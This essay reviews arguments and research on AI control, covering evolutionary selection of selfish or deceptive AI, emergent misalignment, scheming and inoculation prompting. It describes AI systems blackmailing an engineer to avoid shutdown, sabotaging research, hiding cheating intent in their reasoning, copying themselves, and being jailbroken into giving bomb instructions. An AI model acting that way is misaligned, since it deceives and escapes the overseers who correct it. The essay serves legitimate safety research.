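Hendrycks is clearly right about choosing features. But AlphaZero's designers expressed no view on how to play chess beyond winning, while the developers of a language model make many deliberate decisions about tone, honesty and which requests to refuse. Measured by decisions about behavior, people have more design influence over a language model than they had over AlphaZero.

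Even hand-designed programs were hard to predict. If Deep Blue's designers could have predicted its moves, they could have played chess as well as it did. In the first game of the 1997 match, it made a baffling rook move. Murray Campbell, one of the designers, later told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had made the program choose at random. Readable code did not prevent the surprise, but it helped the team fix the bug.

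Deep Blue and AlphaZero were safe to run mainly because they could only output chess moves. A language model has both learned features and a much wider range of outputs, so comparing it with Deep Blue can't show how learned features alone affect control. Stockfish is a better test because its developers replaced its handwritten evaluation with a learned one while its outputs stayed the same. They could no longer read off why the program preferred a position, but it was not noticeably harder to control, since it still returned only legal moves and they still tested each new version over thousands of games.

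Hendrycks could reply, with good reason, that breadth and learning go together in practice, because nobody knows how to write rules for everything a language model does. People therefore accepted learned features partly to get breadth, and that breadth brought abilities that developers discovered only after release.

Handwritten systems can also fail in cases their rules don't cover. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics. The computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die first, because nobody had written a rule about replacing lost fluids. A doctor could read every rule in MYCIN and would still have to notice that this one was missing.

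Written rules also get harder to correct as they multiply. XCON, a program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computer orders, had about 6,200 rules by 1987. Its maintainers changed roughly half of them every year and found this increasingly difficult.

Language models have an advantage here because people can correct them in plain words. A hospital can tell a model never to suggest a dose, and the model will usually apply this to drugs and phrasings that nobody listed. In MYCIN, a programmer would have had to find every rule that led to a dose. But an instruction that the model usually follows is weaker than a rule in code, and anyone who can type to the model can also try to persuade it to ignore its restrictions. Hendrycks notes that within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb.

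The second premise therefore holds for choosing features and for seeing how a system reaches its answers. It also holds for predicting what a system will do, though much of the loss of predictability comes from systems handling a wider range of tasks. It holds only partly for correction, because changing a language model's behaviour is much easier than it was with large rule-based programs, but checking that the change holds everywhere is harder.

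### Did competition drive the change?

Competition explains many of the steps away from hand-design. AlexNet spread because it won a contest by a wide margin, and Stockfish's developers adopted a learned evaluation because it won more games. But competition rewards performance for a given amount of computation, and hand-design sometimes improves that. Stockfish's volunteers spent months designing threat inputs to gain a few rating points, and language-model developers keep their tokenisers largely because the alternatives need more computation. A weaker version of the premise is more accurate, namely that competing developers will replace a transparent part with an opaque one if the opaque one performs sufficiently better.

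The fourth premise is a forecast. Machines already produce update rules, architectures and curricula, although people still choose nearly all the questions and tests. Hendrycks expects people to give up their remaining oversight as AI systems succeed. For example, a company whose AI has written good adverts for a year stops checking each one, then gives the AI a vaguer goal, a bank account and authority over staff. This is plausible, but how much people delegate to a system is separate from how they built it, since a company could stop checking a handwritten program for the same reason.

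### From less control to selfish machines

Hendrycks uses these premises in a larger argument about evolution. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread more than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers build new versions from old ones and copy what succeeds. Selection should then favour whatever helps an AI spread, including harmful traits.

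Suppose a firm runs two equally useful AIs. One is easy to switch off, while the other is so embedded in daily operations that removing it would be expensive. After a few rounds of cost-cutting, the second is more likely to remain, whether or not anyone intended this. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning only that they help an AI spread at the expense of others. Similarly, an AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so a firm using the first may outcompete its rivals.

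The main reply is *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI development meets the three conditions but point out that the conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Wolves and dogs both evolved under these conditions. A wolf that fought for food often left more offspring, but breeders killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became gentle. Boudry and Friederich say Hendrycks establishes natural selection in the broad sense, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that follow only for blind selection.

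Boudry and Friederich call something domesticated when people control its reproduction. Dogs mostly meet this test, but house cats mostly don't, because they choose their own mates. AI systems meet it for now, because people decide which ones to develop, release and copy. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could breed lethal AI while keeping full control of its reproduction.

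### Whether competition undermines domestication

Even if no company wants selfish AI, competition between companies could still produce it. Boudry and Friederich counter that aviation and nuclear power both became much safer in competitive industries. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, regulators set standards, and courts award damages, so unsafe designs tend to lose out to safer ones.

These comparisons are helpful but incomplete. A plane crash is public and its victims include the airline's customers, whereas a model that flatters its users may please the people who decide whether to keep using it. Hendrycks similarly argues that an AI can spread by only appearing useful. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) reports that some language models had become so cautious that consumers complained they were boring. He offers this as evidence that developers select against bad behaviour,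 but it also suggests that customers can push developers to loosen restrictions.

Engineers also understand aeroplanes far better than anyone understands a large neural network. Boudry and Friederich respond that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Some new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but such accidents did not make the selection blind.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, see more danger in this ignorance. They are two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, and they argue that breeding can go wrong even under full human control, because testers can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in 3 of every 100,000 conversations. The chance that 10,000 independent test conversations reveal nothing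 is

$$(1-0.00003)^{10{,}000}\approx 74\%$$

A service with ten million conversations a day would then produce about 300 such failures. This shows that a breeder can approve a dangerous trait without noticing it, not that selection favours selfishness.

An AI that understands what its developers are selecting for might also hide its traits on purpose, behaving well until they release it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would need to be selfish already to have a reason to do this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For the process to count as Darwinian, deceptive selfishness would also have to build up over many generations without developers reacting. This is a good answer to the claim that evolution will produce selfish AI, but it is less reassuring about control because, as they acknowledge, ordinary training might produce a deceptive AI in some other way.

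### When the domestication argument would fail

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could favour AI systems that resist being switched off if systems began copying themselves, with variations and without human supervision, and competed for computing time and money. Such systems would have "gone feral", which might happen by accident or because someone deliberately set up a contest for survival.

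The two sides disagree about how close this is. Boudry wrote in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. They grant that evolution did not produce these abilities, but worry that the abilities could let evolution begin. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, they also warn that imperfect control over copying would itself select for AIs that escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. For that to happen, the escaped copies would have to survive and pass on whatever had helped them escape, and a single act of copying in an experiment does not show that they would.

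Boudry and Friederich also expect natural selection to matter less as intelligence grows, because an AI capable of redesigning itself could plan its own changes and would probably not leave them to blind selection. But a population of AIs that plans its own evolution is not under human control either. Even if their argument is right about selfishness, people may have no say in what the next generation of AI is like.

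### A mathematical model of self-designing AI

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions from verbal arguments alone. Cowen asked for a formal model, since evolutionary biology and economics have many, and proposed two assumptions for it. The first is that people will spread the AIs that please them, at least early on. The second is that people can make something like an employment contract with an AI, rewarding it for results even when they can't observe its effort, and stop investing in AIs that shirk.

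Three years later, Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, supplied a first model. In each generation every program designs successors, and people decide how much computation to give them. The amount of program $n$ in the next generation is

$$y_n(t+1)=\sum_m Q_{nm}\,f_m\,y_m(t)$$

where $y_m(t)$ is the current amount of program $m$, and $Q_{nm}$ is the probability that $m$ proposes $n$ as its successor. The fitness $f_m$ is the computation that people allocate to $m$'s descendants. People control $f$, but $Q$ depends only on the programs. No program ever returns to an earlier design, so the possible histories form an endlessly branching tree.

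In the long run, a program's own fitness matters less than the fitness of its descendants. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B and all its descendants have fitness 2. If each starts with one unit, A's lineage leads by 3 units to 2 after one generation. After ten generations, A's lineage still has 3 units, while B's has $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

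Fitness can fall towards zero if every program designs a single successor worse than itself, because people then have no better program to allocate computation to. Harris proves that this can't happen if there is an upper limit on the fitness that programs can reach and every program has at least some fixed chance η of producing a locked copy, which keeps the same fitness and only reproduces itself. The second condition is called η-locking. Under both conditions, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value, because the locked copies preserve each good design and those of the fittest programs eventually outgrow everything else.

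The result that bears most on Hendrycks's argument concerns deception. Harris supposes that fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and one from deceiving the evaluators, and that programs inherit the two independently:

$$f=f_{\text{capability}}+f_{\text{deception}}$$

Under the same two conditions, the contributions from capability and deception both reach their maximum. If capability can add up to 10 and deception up to 3, the population converges to a total of 13, which its members can reach only by being as capable and as successfully deceptive as possible. People control the computation throughout, so this happens under domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense.

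The result depends on deception increasing a program's fitness. If evaluators reliably caught deception and withheld computation, then by the same theorem programs would become honest, because honesty would add the most fitness. The outcome in the model therefore depends on whether evaluators reward deception by mistake, which is close to Boudry and Friederich's view that everything depends on the breeder's criteria. We can't conclude from the model whether AI will become deceptive. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, such as performance on a computational task. Programs might still exploit flaws in the test, but selection would no longer specifically favour fooling people.

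High fitness doesn't guarantee safety either. If one bad program could cause a catastrophe, a population of almost entirely good programs may still be unsafe.

Harris calls the model "extremely simplified". The AIs in it do not communicate, form coalitions or change how they design successors in response to what people do. Lineages never merge or borrow code, whereas real developers constantly reuse one another's ideas, data and weights. Locking is also a strong assumption. The model covers Cowen's first ingredient, since people can give more computation to AIs that please them. It leaves out contracts because its programs can't respond to incentives. It also assumes that people keep control of computing resources, so it doesn't cover what would happen after AIs escaped that control.

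### What would tell the two sides apart

The question of ferality is easier to check. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list five properties to look for in a system of AI agents: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether changes to its memory, code or tools persist, what produces those changes, what makes some versions spread, and what access it has to the outside world. They want developers to keep records of each agent's lineage, and to forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. These records could show whether agents were spreading, and passing on changes, without anyone's approval. Agents that did so for many generations would no longer count as domesticated under Boudry and Friederich's own test.

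It is harder to test whether competition breeds selfish traits even while people are still in charge. Researchers could give successive generations of commercial models the same tests of deception and resistance to shutdown, then check how the results relate to which models gained users. Hendrycks's argument implies that the more deceptive or less constrained models will tend to win, and that scores will worsen over time. If Boudry and Friederich are right, developers and customers will usually weed such models out. Researchers would have to keep developers from training on the tests, and even then a falling deception score could mean that newer models had become better at recognising a test. Records of what the models did in real use, where nothing suggested a test, would be more convincing.

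## Ways designers still shape what a model learns

More than one behaviour usually fits a model's training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Its inductive prior had favoured running to the right, which wasn't the rule the researchers wanted. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made this mistake much less common.

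Designers of a language model can also add examples that rule out an unwanted behaviour, or they can change the prior so that training favours a different one. Both are harder than in the coin game, because nobody can list all the behaviours that fit a language model's training data.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model further training on a narrow task. They used about 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer never mentioned. When they then asked the model about unrelated things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, some of its answers praised Nazis or recommended violence. According to *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*, GPT-4o gave troubling answers to non-coding questions about 20% of the time. Betley and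 colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two control experiments that help explain the effect. It did not appear when the team trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The effect therefore came from examples in which an assistant slips flawed code to someone who hasn't asked for it, not from flawed code alone. Both "write insecure code" and "harm the user" fit such examples, and training moved the model some way towards the second, broader rule.

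Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found it with training data on many other subjects. They wrote bad advice on eight topics, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set separately. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

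Reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned even though a reward is a single number, which carries far less information about how to behave than thousands of written answers do. Wang and colleagues concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify", probably because the model already contains something that represents it.

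They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as a combination of a few features out of 2.1 million. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and found ten features that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most important, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

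Such features probably come from ordinary text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated similar features in four open-weight models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening single features made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Nobody chose those stories to give a model a villain to imitate, but they became part of the prior that later training draws on.

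Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether a different training schedule could lead to a narrower solution, one that fits the bad examples equally well without the broad misbehaviour. They found no strong example. They could also use a model's internal values before fine-tuning to partly predict how badly it would later answer each test question. Both results suggest that the starting model matters a great deal, although a search over schedules can't rule out a narrow solution.

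The rates vary with the training data, the questions and the grader. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 27% after training on medical or sports data and 35% after training on finance data, using 168 questions with eight answers each. Wang and colleagues found that less artificial training had milder effects. Models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but did not become broadly misaligned.

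Wang and colleagues used only about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide this misalignment, so a model may pass the usual tests but still misbehave when a conversation resembles its bad training data.

### Inoculation prompting

The educational version of the insecure code shows that context can change what a model learns from the same kind of answer. In October 2025 two teams turned this into a method called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training example, then leave it out when people use the model.

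In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation too. They repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. Tested without that instruction, the new model answered in English, but often still in capitals.

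| Habit the model could learn | Fits the plain examples | Fits the examples with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Always Spanish, always capitals | yes | yes |
| Spanish when told to, always capitals | no | yes |
| Spanish when told to, never capitals | no | no |

With the instruction, the first habit still fits, but so does the second. GPT-4.1 already spoke Spanish when told to, so it only had to learn the capitals.

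The arithmetic of training shows why this matters. For each token, training lowers $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Before the model turns its scores for all tokens into probabilities, the correct token has a score $s$, and

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s}=p-1$$

Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The push towards Spanish is then 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, about 20 times weaker. The push towards capitals does not change. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general.

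To test this explanation, researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capital letters. Afterwards, the prompt "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. "You are Alice" worked less well against capital letters, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour, while the model still learned to write insecure code. Telling the model more specifically that its code often has a subtle error also worked, but a similar instruction that didn't mention the error did not. Training on harmless but odd opinions, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, had surprisingly caused some misalignment too, and the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction reduced it. Tan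 and colleagues also report early signs that inoculation can block subliminal learning.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the method to teach a model useful skills from bad data. They trained Qwen2-7B on coding answers that all cheated by returning the value a visible test expected instead of solving the problem. When the training prompts included an instruction asking for code specific to that test, the model later cheated less and solved more problems than when it was trained without one. With two of the four instructions tested, it solved more problems than it had before training. It apparently learned to write proper Python and follow a request from these answers without picking up the cheating.

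Before training, developers can choose an instruction by checking how strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour. In the four cases where Wichers and colleagues could measure it, the correlation between the strength of this effect and the instruction's later benefit ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often fail to bring out the behaviour at all, possibly because the model refuses harmful requests.

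Small changes in wording can also weaken the effect. In an experiment on flattery, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but it was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave". Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to misbehave when asked to. Developers also have to know in advance which trait they want to prevent, and nobody had predicted emergent misalignment.

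Inoculation mostly changes when a trait appears. Tan and colleagues brought the broad misbehaviour back in an inoculated model by telling it that it writes secure code, which isn't a request for anything bad. The model had probably learned to misbehave in certain contexts, and nobody knows exactly which ones.

### Which goals does training favour?

A model with emergent misalignment misbehaves openly, so its developers can notice. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the more dangerous case of a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training because it expects this to help it gain power later. Its behaviour looks the same as an honest model's until it has a chance to act.

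Much of the case for expecting schemers rests on a counting argument. *counting arguments in ai safety* sets out the general form: if a process draws from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. Applied to scheming, the argument runs as follows:

1. Many different goals could lead an AI to seek power after training, from making money to filling the world with copies of itself.
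2. An AI with any of these goals could have a reason to score well in training, because scoring well would help it survive with its goal intact.
3. Far fewer goals would make an AI score well because it wants what its developers want.
4. So most of the models that score well are schemers, and without a reason to think otherwise, developers should expect to get one.

Carlsmith also considers an argument from simplicity. A schemer can have almost any goal, so training could produce one that is simpler to represent than "be helpful in the way the developers mean". Since neural networks tend towards simple solutions, this might favour schemers. Carlsmith finds this argument much less persuasive than the counting argument, partly because the difference in simplicity seems small. Overall, he puts the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed AIs that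 are sophisticated enough to scheme.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. The small network that Mingard and colleagues trained on half of its possible inputs illustrates their point. If every function that fit that half were equally likely, the network would have done no better than chance on the other half, but it did far better when the target was simple.

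What the count leaves out is how probable training makes each candidate. Let $N_s$ and $N_h$ be the numbers of scheming and honest models that score well, and let $w_s$ and $w_h$ be the average probability that training produces any particular one of each kind. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{honest})}=\frac{N_s}{N_h}\times\frac{w_s}{w_h}$$

Suppose there are a million schemers for every honest model. If each schemer is a thousand times less probable than each honest model, schemers are still favoured by 1,000 to 1, but if each is ten million times less probable, honest models are favoured by 10 to 1. Nobody knows how probable each schemer is relative to each honest model, so the number of each kind can't tell us which is more likely.

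Carlsmith's argument has a weaker, "hazy" version that is less vulnerable to this objection because it doesn't depend on every goal being equally likely. On this version, there seem to be many ways for training to end in scheming, and this deserves serious weight until someone explains why training would avoid them all. Another reply is that networks generalise well partly because researchers spent decades finding methods that work, and they have no such experience with scheming. This reply has some merit, since Mingard and colleagues made their network generalise badly just by changing its starting weights.

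Belrose and Pope are right that counting alone is no evidence, but their example doesn't show that training favours the goals developers want. Their network did well on simple targets and badly on complex ones, and nobody has established whether "do what the developers mean" is more like a simple target or a complex one. Emergent misalignment is better evidence about real models. It shows that a prior learned from human text can favour a broad harmful trait over a narrow one, but only when the training examples already point towards harm. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces a hidden goal.

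### Teaching a model the reasons

Anthropic has tried to change the prior directly by training its Claude models on text about how an AI should behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments. Its three tests each give a model a goal in a fictional workplace and an unethical way to achieve it: blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut the model down, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime.

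They tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour over the three tests.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
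| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

In the advice data, a user describes a dilemma, such as a copyright dispute about AI-generated content, and the model helps the user think it through. In the tests, the model faces the dilemma itself and can act on its decision. Despite this large difference, the advice data worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests.

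Kutasov and colleagues then ran a broader automated audit covering many situations unlike the tests. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Released models differed similarly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations very different from them it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

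If developers train a model on cases like those in their own tests, its scores improve whether or not the model does, and the developers lose a way to notice problems.

The quality of the advice mattered more than its other features. People wrote Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Claude then wrote the dilemmas, drafted the answers and rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution better. Without that rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1%. People therefore influenced thousands of examples through one document and a procedure, although a model wrote every example.

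One of the instructions that the researchers tried with the test-like dilemmas told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. They placed it before well-behaved answers during training, and this reduced misbehaviour more than training without it. The result fits the explanation for inoculation, applied in reverse. A good answer is more surprising after a ruthless instruction, so it should change the weights more.

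Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the misbehaviour originally came from fiction. On this view, when the safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as a typical fictional AI would. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 did misbehave more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This resembles what Vetter and colleagues found about villains in web text.

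To remedy this, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on more text, consisting of documents that discuss the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. None of it dealt specifically with blackmail, but in their best version the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The trained models still gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they had not fully taken on the character in the documents.

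OpenAI researchers got a less encouraging result from a similar idea in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* They trained a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model less aligned in situations close to those described, but this effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and agents, the two kinds of documents led to similar scores.

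The two companies used different models and documents. Anthropic also combined its documents with carefully written conversations, and its later reinforcement learning rewarded good behaviour instead of just reasoning ability. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Some training carries over to situations unlike those it covered, but developers still have to test to find out which training does.

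### Networks with fewer connections

Designers can also build a network so that people can see what it has learned. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) do this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by limiting the number of connections. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 is left. This limit is a hard prior on how many connections the network has, but training determines which ones.

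Researchers at OpenAI trained these networks on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it. These sets, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing a string needs just nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, attention uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

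Gao and colleagues predicted a failure in a sparse network by studying its circuit for lists. Python marks a list with square brackets, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets at the end. The network estimates the depth by averaging a bracket detector's output over all the tokens so far. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. After ten tokens, a flat list averages 0.1 and a nested one 0.2, so a cut-off of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list averages only 0.05, so the network should treat it as flat. The researchers tested long lists and found this error. Ordinary networks of similar ability made it too, so studying the sparse network revealed a weakness in networks that nobody could interpret.

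But a sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary one of the same ability. Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, whereas Solar Open 2 has 250 billion weights. They think such networks are unlikely ever to match leading models, and suggest using them to study how ordinary networks work.

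To do this, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one and learned translations between the two networks' internal values. When they changed the sparse network's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second attempt on a different task worked less well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that many of the weights left in sparse networks have a meaning of their own, unlike those in ordinary networks.

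### Confining knowledge to one part of a network

*Gradient Routing* (2024) leaves the connections alone and controls where in the network each example can cause learning. A person labels some of the data and assigns them to a region. For an example $z$, each weight $\theta_e$ changes by

$$\Delta\theta_e=-\epsilon\,\alpha_e(z)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_e}$$

where $L$ is the error, $\epsilon$ the step size, and $\alpha_e(z)$ usually 1 inside the assigned region and 0 outside it. If text about viruses can change only one small block of weights, developers can delete that block after training and remove much of what the model knows about viruses.

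The labels don't have to be complete. Once the block predicts text about viruses well, an unlabelled page on the subject produces little error, so the rest of the network learns little about viruses from it. Tan and colleagues point out that inoculation prompting may work in a similar way, with the instruction serving the same role as the block.

The largest language model in the original experiments had about 700 million weights. Deleting the block greatly reduced the targeted knowledge but also made the model slightly worse at predicting other text. Anthropic has since described a related method for storing potentially dangerous knowledge in modules that a developer can switch on or off.

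### Concepts that people can name

A concept bottleneck makes a network base its output on concepts that people have chosen. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained a network to grade arthritis from knee X-rays. It first estimated features that doctors use, such as bone spurs, and then computed the grade from those estimates alone. It was about as accurate as an ordinary network. If a doctor corrected an estimate, the grade changed accordingly.

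Language is harder because nobody can list every concept that a text might need. Designers therefore usually add a second path. In simplified form, the scores for the next token are

$$\text{scores}=\sum_k c_k\,v_k+r$$

where $c_k$ says how strongly concept $k$ is present, $v_k$ is that concept's learned effect on each token, and $r$ is everything the named concepts miss. Someone can set $c_k$ to zero to remove a concept's direct effect. But if $r$ does much of the work, the same information can reach the output through it, and the list of concepts gives a false impression of how the model works.

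The largest model of this kind is probably Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in 2026. It has 8 billion weights, and the company says it is about 90% as capable as comparable models. That is a much smaller loss than weight sparsity causes, but a list of concepts also explains much less than a complete circuit.

### Reasoning in readable text

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can read these steps. At each layer, attention lets a token use internal values from earlier tokens, but only values computed in lower layers. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the network has layers must therefore pass through the written text.

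A model's written reasoning gives overseers useful evidence. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for insecure code, its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona, whereas the original model often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. In another OpenAI study from 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues used one model to monitor another for cheating on coding tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions.

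Reasoning in words is limited by how little information each token can carry. Solar Open 2 has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, so each one conveys at most $\log_2 196{,}608\approx17.6$ bits. A list of 4,096 internal values at 16 bits each could hold 65,536 bits, about 3,700 times as much. Networks can't use all of that capacity, but the gap gives designers a reason to try passing internal values from step to step without turning them into words. Researchers have built small models that do this, but people can't read their reasoning directly.

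Developers can also lose readable reasoning without changing the architecture. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and went on cheating. To keep the reasoning informative, developers have to avoid training the model to make its reasoning look good, even when they dislike the content.

Readable reasoning is used much more widely than sparse weights, gradient routing or concept bottlenecks, including in commercial models far larger than those in any of the experiments. Developers adopted it because writing out the steps made models better at mathematics and code. They have therefore had a competitive reason to use it so far, but would have one to abandon it if a model that reasoned in internal numerical values performed clearly better.
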